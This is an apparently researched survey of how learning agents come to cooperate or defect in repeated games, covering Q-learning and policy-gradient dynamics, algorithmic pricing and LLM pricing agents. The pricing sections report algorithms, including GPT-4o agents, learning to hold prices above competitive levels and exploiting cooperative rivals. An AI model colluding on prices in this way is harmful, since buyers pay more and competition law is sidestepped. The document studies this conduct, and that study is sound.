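The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran an early replay experiment on cooperation. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), he used a genetic algorithm to search for good strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The algorithm copied the better strategies, mixed their parts and added random changes. Each strategy had 64 genes that set its move after every possible history of the last three rounds, and six more that stood in for a history at the start of the game. Each gene had two versions, so there were about 10²¹ possible strategies.

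Each run began with 20 random strategies, which played games of 151 moves against eight fixed opponents. Axelrod had picked these opponents to represent the entries in his earlier computer tournament. He let each population evolve for 50 generations and did 40 runs under the same conditions.

Most runs produced strategies much like tit for tat, the winner of the tournament, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. But in 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy scored substantially better than tit for tat by exploiting some opponents. It defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then kept exploiting opponents that tolerated defection and returned to mutual cooperation with the rest. At that rate, a set of five runs would have about a 20 per cent chance of producing no such exploiter (0.725⁵).

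The exploiters succeeded because their opponents never changed. Axelrod also simulated ten populations in which the strategies played each other. Cooperation fell at first, because there were few reciprocators to reward it, and then rose as reciprocating strategies spread.

Axelrod's strategies adapted by selection, as the bacteria did. Most trained agents instead learn from their own rewards, and it's not obvious that this leads to the same result.

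### Why repetition creates many equilibria

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the game is repeated, but repetition adds others because a player's move can affect what the partner does next. How much that matters depends on the discount factor γ, the weight a player gives to a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. A player who gets R in every round has a discounted total of R + γR + γ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − γ).

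Suppose both players use grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A player who defects first gets T once and P in every later round, for a discounted total of T + γP/(1 − γ). Continuing to cooperate is better if γ > (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, γ must be above one half.

The same threat can enforce many other arrangements. For example, the players could cooperate in two rounds out of three and punish any departure from that pattern. According to the folk theorem, almost any arrangement that gives both players more than mutual defection can be an equilibrium if they care enough about the future. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless.

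Knowing the equilibria is therefore little help in predicting what players will do. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) notes that the folk theorem has been a poor guide to when people cooperate in laboratory games. For learning agents, the outcome depends on which equilibrium's basin of attraction they start in, and theory has made less progress on these basins. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent counterpart of the folk theorem for learners, by Askenazi-Golan and others. That theorem shows that, for a wide range of equilibria, agents that start close enough to one will converge to it, but it doesn't establish how large each basin is.

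The outcome with the largest basin of attraction need not be the best one. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models a population whose members restart their interaction whenever the two partners' moves differ. Stable cooperation has to begin with a period of mutual defection, so that restarting lowers a player's payoff. Sequences with a longer defection period than necessary have lower payoffs than the most efficient sequences but larger basins.

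### A learner with eight numbers

Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. If the agent remembers one round, there are four situations: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own last move first. Each situation allows two actions, so the table has eight entries. After each round, the agent updates only the entry it has just used:

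Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the larger of the two entries for that situation. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. For example, suppose an entry is 5, the reward is 3, the larger entry for the new situation is 6, γ is 0.6 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6, so the entry rises by a tenth of the difference, to 5.16.

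The agent usually takes the action with the higher entry, but with a small probability ε, called the exploration rate, it tries the other one. Without exploration, it might never discover that a neglected action has become the better one.

A strategy in this setting is a list of preferred actions for the four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. A strategy is a symmetric fixed point if, when both players use it and have learned its true values, those values give neither player a reason to change. Only three of the 16 can be fixed points, as Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*:

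| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise.

Tit for tat is missing from the table because it is not the best reply to itself. Suppose an agent has just cooperated while its tit-for-tat partner defected. Under tit for tat, the agent would now defect while its partner copies its earlier cooperation, and the two would keep taking turns exploiting each other. If the agent cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes, which a patient agent prefers. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that, with a tit-for-tat partner, a patient learner comes to always cooperate and an impatient one to always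 defect.

### When win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium

Consider two players who both use win-stay, lose-shift and have just cooperated. If neither deviates, each gets R in this round and R in the next. If one of them defects, it gets T. The moves now differ, so both defect in the next round and get P. After that they have made the same move again, so both return to cooperation. The deviation therefore affects only two rounds, and cooperating is better if

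R + γR > T + γP, or γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

The same comparison applies after mutual defection. After a mismatch, defecting is always better, because the partner will defect next and cooperating would only delay the return to cooperation.

With the most familiar payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. Since γ must be below 1, win-stay, lose-shift is never an equilibrium in this version of the game. Lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 reduces the threshold to (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, so the strategy becomes an equilibrium for any γ above 0.5. A small change in one payoff can therefore remove an equilibrium, independently of chance or history.

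Grim trigger is still an equilibrium with the familiar payoffs if γ is above one half, but exploration easily disrupts it. One random defection sends both players into mutual defection, and they get out only if both happen to cooperate in the same round. Win-stay, lose-shift players recover from a random defection within two rounds. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared in the simulations in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026). For learners that keep exploring, the main candidates in practice are therefore always defect and win-stay, lose-shift.

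### From always defect to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues prove that a learner can start as a habitual defector and end up playing win-stay, lose-shift. The proof depends on optimistic initial values, meaning that some entries in the learner's value table start higher than its experience will justify. It also assumes strict self-play, in which both players use and update one shared table.

In their experiments, T is 3.8, R is 3.6, P is 2, S is 1.8 and γ is 0.6. Always defecting is then worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and always cooperating with a cooperator is worth 9. An invented starting table shows how the proof works. All entries favour defection at first, but the entries for cooperating are not much lower:

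| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| After DD | 6 | 7 |
| After CC | 8 | 8.5 |

The players begin after mutual defection (DD) and don't explore. They keep defecting, and each time their estimate of the value of defecting after DD drops towards its true level of 5. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls below 6 after 17 rounds. Cooperating after DD, which they haven't tried, then looks better, so both players switch to it.

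The players now alternate between CC and DD, because they cooperate after DD and defect after CC. The value of defecting after CC drifts down towards 6.5, the value of alternating forever. After two more visits to CC, it falls from 8.5 to just under 8, and the players switch to cooperating there too, which makes their strategy win-stay, lose-shift. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the value of cooperating rises from 8 towards 9, so they have no reason to change again.

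The players switch each time because their current habit does worse than expected while an untried action keeps its high initial value. If the value of cooperating after DD had started at 4, the value of defecting would never have fallen below it, and the players would have defected forever. If the value of cooperating after CC had started below 6.5, the players would not have made the second switch. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate such failures by violating their conditions one at a time.

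Nothing is random in this version without exploration, so a hundred replays from the same starting table would all end the same way. Starting from a different table could lead all hundred to the opposite outcome. This is Beatty's causal dependence without unpredictability, and someone who changed only the random seed would mistake it for convergence.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore a little. If the step size α and exploration rate ε are small enough, the players reach a cooperative strategy with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They tested this by running the algorithm 100 times for each of several combinations of α and ε, always from optimistic values and for 2,000 rounds. The players learned to cooperate in a larger share of runs when α and ε were small, and in none when ε was 0.2. Random moves make a partner less reliable, which reduces the advantage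 of cooperating. With the payoffs above, cooperating after CC beats defecting by 0.76 when nobody explores, but by only about 0.12 when each player makes the wrong move a fifth of the time.

They also replaced the table with a small neural network, whose initial values a programmer cannot set directly. Instead, they first trained the network against a random partner. This has a similar effect to optimistic initial values, because a partner who cooperates half the time leads the network to expect higher payoffs than two defectors would get. The network then played itself and moved from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 updates. This experiment had five runs, which is few for estimating how often training would fail.

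The shared table is a bigger limitation. With two separate learners, one can cooperate while the other still defects, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time, although they kept switching strategies.

### Policy gradients and the pull of defection

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) report a much less encouraging result. Their agents also played against themselves with one round of memory, but learned by policy gradient, which stores the probability of each action in each situation and raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. The researchers set R to 1 and P to 0, varied the temptation T, and set the sucker's payoff S to −1.5T. Each game had a 5 per cent chance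 of ending after every round, and play began as though both players had just cooperated.

Cooperation arose robustly only when the temptation was so low that the game was no longer a social dilemma. Cooperative equilibria also existed at higher temptations. With a 95 per cent chance of another round, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in this game for any temptation below 1.95. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that mutual defection often has the larger basin of attraction. They don't state how many runs they used, so the result is better evidence of a general tendency than of any particular failure rate.

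A plausible mechanism is that agents that start out nearly random don't yet reward or punish each other. Defection then brings a higher payoff in every situation and doesn't reduce later payoffs, so both agents learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. Afterwards, an agent that tries cooperating meets a defector and learns to stop. The first step is consistent with Bertrand and colleagues' mathematical result that always defect is the only fixed point when both players choose at random.

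The two experiments used different games as well as different learning algorithms, so either could explain the difference between their results. In Bertrand and colleagues' game, a player who cooperates with a defector loses only 0.2 compared with defecting, while mutual cooperation brings 1.6 more than mutual defection. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's dilemmas, the loss is more than 1.5 and the gain is 1, so trying to cooperate is riskier. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changed only the algorithm.

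Lerer and Peysakhovich also explain why the result doesn't contradict evolutionary models, in which cooperation often spreads. A few tit-for-tat mutants in a large population of defectors lose one round to each defector, but they gain a lot whenever they meet each other. With only two learners, one that starts to reciprocate gets no such gain, because its only partner still defects.

Geng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their study, a population of agents used actor–critic learning, a relative of policy gradient, to choose among 100 strategies. Each strategy had fixed probabilities of cooperating after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection. The population first moved to always defect, then to tit for tat, and then to a more forgiving version of it. It then cycled through several strategies while the cooperation rate stayed close to one. Choosing between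 whole strategies in a population probably helped, because an agent could adopt reciprocity in a single step and meet others that had done the same.

### Exploration that fades and exploration that continues

Many experimenters reduce the exploration rate during training until it is almost zero. Each agent then settles on one strategy, which makes the result easy to classify. But an agent that has stopped exploring updates only the values of the actions it already prefers, so if its value for another action is too low by accident, it never corrects it. Two runs may end differently only because one pair of agents happened to be defecting and the other cooperating when exploration ran out, and neither pair changed afterward.

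Fading exploration doesn't have to produce a mixture of outcomes. Geng and colleagues ran 100 pairs of Q-learners that started as defectors and whose exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01. On average, the agents moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 5, so the threshold for γ was 0.25. Conditions were favourable because γ was 0.999, far above that threshold.

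Too little exploration can also produce cooperation that has no strategic basis. Geng and colleagues studied a one-shot game between learners without memory, in which defection is always better and no threat is possible. Learners with optimistic starting values still cooperated most of the time if they explored rarely enough. They had similar value tables and tended to switch actions together, so each mostly cooperated with a cooperating partner and defected against a defecting one, which made cooperation look better than it was. This happens only when the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner, or about 0.29 when the benefit is twice the cost. Above this rate, agents defect against cooperators often enough to learn that defection is better.

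Such agents would look cooperative in their training records, but testing them with a defecting partner would show that their cooperation does not depend on what the partner does.

When exploration continues at a constant rate, agents keep testing the actions they neglect. An unlucky streak can reverse the order of two values and change an agent's strategy, and a later streak can change it back. The agents never settle on one strategy, but their starting values matter less over time. Schaefer simulated pairs of separate Q-learners with constant exploration rates from 0.01 to 0.1. He counted a pair as cooperative only if its strategies restored cooperation after mutual defection and left neither player open to repeated exploitation. The boundary between games that led to defection and games that led to cooperation was about the same for optimistic and pessimistic starting values.

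Schaefer also compared the learners with people who had played the repeated game in laboratories. Q-learners generally cooperated more in the games where people cooperated more, with correlations above 0.8. This suggests that the payoffs affect rather different kinds of learner in similar ways.

Besides exploration, sampling error is also a source of noise. Some learners update their tables with the average over a batch of rounds, and smaller batches give less accurate estimates. Geng and colleagues show that these errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, and that escapes from an equilibrium become exponentially rarer as batches grow. In their simulations, agents that started as defectors moved to cooperation sooner with small batches.

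They tested this in a stag hunt, a game in which defecting on a cooperator brings no gain, with R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Cooperation and defection are both equilibria, but the exponent that governs escape is 64 times larger for cooperation. Noise therefore moves agents out of defection far more often than out of cooperation. A prisoner's dilemma is less favourable to cooperation, but noise can still help. Martucci and colleagues report that Barfuss and Meylahn studied the repeated game with one round of memory and found that finite batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation compared with noiseless learning.

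Martucci and colleagues examine how far an agent moves towards its newly learned values after each batch, another setting that programmers usually choose for stability. They analyse the choice between grim trigger and always defect in games where both are equilibria. Slower updating does not change the equilibria, but it enlarges the basin of whichever one has the advantage in the differences between its action values, so it can favour cooperation in one game and defection in another. Two developers who train agents on the same game could therefore get different dispositions because of a setting that neither thinks of as affecting cooperation.

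### Measuring the time spent cooperating

If agents never settle, a researcher can't count the runs that end in cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer count time instead. Each of the two players has one of 16 strategies at any moment, which gives 256 possible pairs. For each pair of strategies π, they measure its share of a run of N rounds:

O(π) = (number of rounds in which the players hold π) / N

They prove that, for given payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate, and a small enough step size, certain pairs of strategies keep recurring forever, whatever the starting point. In these pairs, each strategy is a best reply to some strategy, though not necessarily to the other one in the pair. The proof works because exploring agents can, by chance, act as if they were following any strategy for long enough that each learns the best reply to the other. A run that reaches always defect or cooperation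 will therefore eventually leave it.

They conjecture, with support from simulations but no proof, that the shares of time settle down to the same values from every starting table. If this is true, the starting table has no effect in the long run, and cooperation is convergent in the sense that every run ends up spending the same share of its time cooperating.

To predict which behaviour takes up more time, they compare how hard it is for noise to dislodge the players from always defect and from win-stay, lose-shift. They measure this by the difference between the values of the two actions in the situation where that difference is smallest. When exploration is very rare, the comparison is simple. A player who cooperates once with an always-defector loses P − S. A player who defects once on a win-stay, lose-shift partner loses γ(R − P) in the next round but gains T − R now. Win-stay, lose-shift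 is the more stable of the two if γ(R − P) − (T − R) > P − S, which means that

γ > (T − R)/(R − P) + (P − S)/(R − P).

The first fraction is the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium at all. The second is an additional requirement that grows with the loss from cooperating with a defector. For a general exploration rate, where an agent acts at random with probability ε, the boundary is

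γ = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)(2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T))).

Cooperation requires a higher γ when the learners explore more. The formula is a heuristic because it ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations around each equilibrium.

Applied to the games in this section, with exploration very rare, it gives the following thresholds:

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | γ for an equilibrium | γ for cooperation to dominate | γ in the experiment |
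|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | never | never | – |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | never | – |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 (Bertrand and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 5, 4, 0, −1 (Geng and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 1.5, 1, 0, −2.25 (one case of Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule) | 0.5 | never | 0.95 |

The second column refers to win-stay, lose-shift. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, this strategy can be an equilibrium, but the formula never predicts that learners will spend most of their time playing it. The two experiments that found cooperation lie well inside the predicted region. Lerer and Peysakhovich's games lie outside it for every temptation above 1, because their sucker's payoff is so low. The formula applies to Q-learners, not policy gradients, so it can't establish why their agents failed to cooperate, but it makes the payoffs at least as plausible an explanation as the algorithm.

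Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting tables for each and 200 million rounds per run. They called an outcome cooperative if cooperative strategies took up more than half of the time the players spent in the five most important pairs of strategies. The boundary predicted cooperation with a macro F1 score of about 0.91 to 0.92. This score averages performance on cooperative and uncooperative cases, and it is 1 for perfect prediction and at most 0.5 for a rule that always gives the same answer.

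The score depends on whether cooperation is measured by the players' strategies or their moves. Measured by moves, the boundary scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the boundary, on the side where it predicts cooperation, the players spent much of their time in rounds where one cooperated and the other defected. The boundary is therefore better at predicting when mutual defection stops dominating than when mutual cooperation starts to dominate. Over a whole run, the two players were exploited about equally often in these mismatched rounds, so neither consistently exploited the other.

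When step sizes and exploration rates were low, the ten starting tables still led to different shares of time after 200 million rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer left most of these settings out of their main test. If their conjecture is right, those runs would eventually agree, but a developer who trains with low rates for any realistic period would still find that cooperation depends on the starting values.

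## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers face a social dilemma. Each earns more by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. In the standard model, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they choose their prices at the same time. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where xᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ))

and pᵢ is firm i's price. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Profit per period is (p₁ − 1)q₁. In a single period, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 1.473, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, point out that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if these are the only two prices, with the high price as the cooperative move:

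| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Mutual cooperation raises each firm's profit by 51 per cent. Prices rise by 31 per cent, and the share of potential buyers who make a purchase falls from 94 to 73 per cent. Cooperation harms buyers, who are not players in the game, and the public is better off if the agents defect. A disposition to cooperate with other agents is therefore not good in itself. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between firms, so algorithms that reach high prices without communicating might escape it.

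### A thousand sessions per setting

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the founding experiment. Each of two firms used a Q-learner that chose among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, based on both firms' prices in the previous period. Each Q-learner's table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations. The discount factor was 0.95. The exploration rate, which is the probability of choosing a price at random, fell from 1 as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. At the β the researchers examined most closely, the rate was still 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. A session ended when neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

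They ran 1,000 sessions per setting, and tried 10,000 combinations of step size and β. Their measure of collusion is the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per firm at the end, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. A profit of 0.32, for instance, gives a gain of about 85 per cent. The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across the whole grid. In the setting with the closest analysis it was 85 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 points across sessions.

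Prices varied more than profits. The two firms settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37 per cent, and in the rest prices cycled. Siegieda (2026) warns that averages over runs can hide distinct clusters of behaviour, but here every group earned high profits. Even sessions with cycles of three or more periods had an average gain of 79 per cent. High profits are therefore convergent across seeds, but the prices that produce them are contingent. The twelve *E. coli* populations showed the same contrast between fitness and genes.

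Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) replicated the result in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, training 1,024 pairs of pricing algorithms in the same market. They measured prices instead of profits. On average, prices ended 67 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If both firms charge the same price, this corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 87 per cent, because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

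### The forced price cut

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a threat, where a firm doesn't undercut its rival because the rival's response would make undercutting unprofitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this genuine collusion, and call collusion spurious when prices stay high only because the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

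To tell the two apart, the researchers in the 2020 experiment waited until training was over, then forced one firm to cut its price for a single period to the level that maximised its immediate profit. After that, the firm went back to its learned strategy. The rival lowered its own price in the next period, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and typically cost the firm 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit. When the forced cut was small, both firms went lower still before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as punishment and would be odd if prices were just returning to their stable level.

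Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern with the same test, but further tests made them doubt that it shows punishment. When they forced a firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Grim trigger also reacts to any departure from the usual prices, which weakens this evidence against punishment. Calvano and colleagues make that point about a similar earlier finding in their 2023 paper, though they admit it is puzzling that a firm would learn by trial and error to punish price rises.

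A second test followed each pair from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so the recovery would have followed any disturbance. Training did contribute, since pairs with random tables returned only 70 per cent of the time and took 14 periods instead of 5. Even so, a return to high prices is weak evidence about why the firms left them.

The most damaging test was whether either firm could earn more by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze each firm's strategy and calculated the other firm's best possible long-run reply. That reply would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average, and in all but one pair, at least one firm could have gained. The 2020 study had found that both firms played best replies at their usual prices in about half of sessions, with an average loss of 0.2 per cent from not playing them. Lopes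 de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one-step improvements, whereas theirs lets a firm keep deviating. In five pairs that they trained under the original stopping rule, the available gain was still 10.4 per cent. The learned responses therefore deter a single price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts, and prices stay high largely because neither firm tries such a series.

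This may be partly specific to learning with tables. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, a 2023 study, found that Q-learners with neural networks lowered their prices in response to a rival's price cuts but generally accommodated its price rises.

### How far the result depends on the setting

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated a few algorithms that used batteries to buy and sell a storable good, knowing only past market prices and their own payoffs. These algorithms, too, soon reached seemingly collusive decisions, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration. An agent that stops exploring cannot correct an underestimate of an action's value (see the previous section), and in a market the neglected action is undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves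 that high prices can persist for this reason among any number of Q-learning firms once experimentation ends, and gives a lower bound on the probability that they emerge.

Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the kind of exploration matters. They simulated two firms selling identical products that cost 1 to make, to buyers willing to pay up to 2. The firms had no memory, so neither could punish the other, and the only equilibrium was to price just above cost. With random exploration, prices almost always fell to 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When optimistic starting values were the only source of exploration, prices stayed far higher. But firms with memory and patience kept prices high even with random exploration, and earned over 80 per cent of monopoly profits. Poor exploration therefore explains some high prices, but probably not all. However, the evidence that the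 rest are genuine collusion again comes from the forced price cut.

den Boer and colleagues studied the two-price version, where it is possible to identify every strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium there only once the exploration rate is below 29 per cent. They let exploration fade at different speeds and counted how many of 1,000 runs ended with both firms playing win-stay, lose-shift or both playing grim trigger:

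| β | Period when win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Runs ending in either strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

At the middle speed, about 4 per cent of runs ended in always defect and about half ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. The strategy therefore varies much more across seeds than profits do in the 15-price market. A constant exploration rate could reduce cooperation substantially. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula in the previous section gives the same prediction, because with these payoffs and rare exploration, cooperation would dominate only if the discount factor exceeded 1.18, which is impossible.

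The other main objection is that learning takes impractically long when random pricing fades slowly. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, firms at the midpoint of the parameter grid needed 850,000 periods to settle. With a new price every five minutes, that is about eight years, and each firm would charge random prices for nearly a year in total. Calvano and colleagues note that profits start rising long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their software in simulation.

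Their variations on the market had these effects:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

The figure for 100 prices is less reliable than the others. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that firms with 100 prices got only 24 per cent of the way to the monopoly price, a profit gain of about 37 per cent. But they stopped training after two million periods, and a table for 100 prices has a million entries, so the average entry had only two updates. Cooperation was weakest with 100 prices, and results also varied least between seeds. The standard deviation of the price measure fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to under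 0.003 with 100.

The learning algorithm matters too. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a simple game in which deterministic learners always came to cooperate and learners with random exploration never did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, adds that Q-learners that explore enough do not collude, and that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. High prices are therefore convergent across a fairly wide range of markets when the sellers are patient Q-learners that have a memory and reduce their exploration slowly, but they are contingent on the learning method.

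### New partners

A firm that trains its pricing software in simulation will face a rival in the market that the software has never trained with. Calvano and colleagues simulated this by re-pairing firms from different sessions, with exploration switched off but learning still on. The profit gain immediately fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

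In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of firms in a similar market with 20 prices, where profit gains averaged 70 to 87 per cent. They then froze the strategies and matched firms whose training had differed only in the random seed. On average the new pairs earned competitive profits, and playing for longer did not raise them. When the researchers let the firms learn again, collusion largely returned, but only after a very long time.

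To see why, they compared two pairs that had converged on the same high price, and found that the pairs responded quite differently to a forced price cut. Each firm had learned how to respond to its own partner's moves, and a new partner made different moves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this with 2,000 random matchings of frozen firms, in which the price measure fell from 67 to 13 per cent. It fell just as far when the two firms came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement about the price level did not cause the fall.

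They also tested the firms against scripted sellers. One used grim trigger and began at a cooperative price, so a trained firm could have kept prices high by not undercutting it. Instead, 77 per cent of the 2,048 firms undercut it within four periods and set off permanent retaliation. Against a seller that always charged the monopoly price, the firms' prices averaged only 22 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. These firms look cooperative with their training partners, but they exploit an unconditional cooperator.

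Standard Q-learners therefore do not converge on collusion across partners, and they do not learn a cooperative disposition. The recovery that Calvano and colleagues found shows that Q-learners can build a new arrangement with each new partner if they keep learning, but the firm bears the cost of that learning.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices could transfer when each firm remembered only its own last price and not its rival's. In the settings where such firms learned to charge high prices, they charged almost the same prices against rivals they had not trained with. A firm that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond to a cut, so no threat of retaliation supports these prices, and a rival could probably exploit these firms by undercutting them. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report simulations in which more sophisticated algorithms exploited seemingly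 collusive ones. They suggest that better algorithms may reduce the problem. Eschenbaum and colleagues worry more about firms that coordinate on the design of their software, such as what it remembers, and then train it separately.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary of Assad and colleagues (2024), adopting such a tool raised profit margins only when several competitors used one. Better demand prediction alone should have benefited a station whatever its rivals did, so the pattern suggests that the higher margins came from how the tools interacted.

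The evidence from the German petrol market doesn't show that the pricing tools learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues note that studies of this kind typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices, and firms rarely disclose what their software does. If competitors buy from the same supplier, their similar software could set similar prices without having learned to respond to rivals. The market has also run only once, so we can't tell whether the same outcome would happen again.

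### Language models as price setters

Language models avoid some of the obstacles that make Q-learners unlikely to be used to set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they need no long training in the market and can work in many environments from written instructions. Fish and colleagues, who ran early experiments with LLM pricing agents in 2024, found that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless differences in prompt wording could substantially change how high the prices went.

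*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapted their design to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In three runs of 300 rounds, two copies of the model set prices in a market with the same type of demand as Calvano and colleagues used. The experimenters compared a "collusive" prompt with a "competitive" one, without changing the system message (the model's standing instruction). They then asked whether further training on rational or moral preferences would reduce collusion. With so few runs, even three matching outcomes are compatible with up to 63 per cent of runs going the other way, by the calculation in the first section.

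More sessions with GPT-4o would show how much its prices vary with sampling and with the prompt, but not how much they vary between training runs. Pairing two copies of one model also gives little evidence of how different agents would price against each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that existing studies typically use identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms choose different models, write private prompts, update at different times and have different information. In its own model, agents can differ, and each sees only its own price, sales and profit. Whether a Q-learner keeps prices high depends on training that takes hundreds of thousands of periods, whereas a firm using a language model may be able to change the outcome with one sentence in the prompt.

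## Deep learning agents that share resources in simulated worlds

In the games described so far, an agent cooperates by choosing a move or a price. Sharing a fishery or a pasture takes many small actions, so an agent has to learn both whether and how to cooperate or defect. Researchers study this in simulated worlds, usually small grids where agents move around, collect food and get in each other's way. A table with an entry for every situation would be too large, so the agents use neural networks to choose actions from what they see. Reinforcement learning with neural networks is called deep reinforcement learning.

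### Gathering and Wolfpack

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two of the best-known worlds of this kind. Each agent was a Q-learner that used a small neural network instead of a table. It saw a coloured image of the squares around it, mostly those in front, and could step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. The agents learned separately, and each treated the other as part of the environment.

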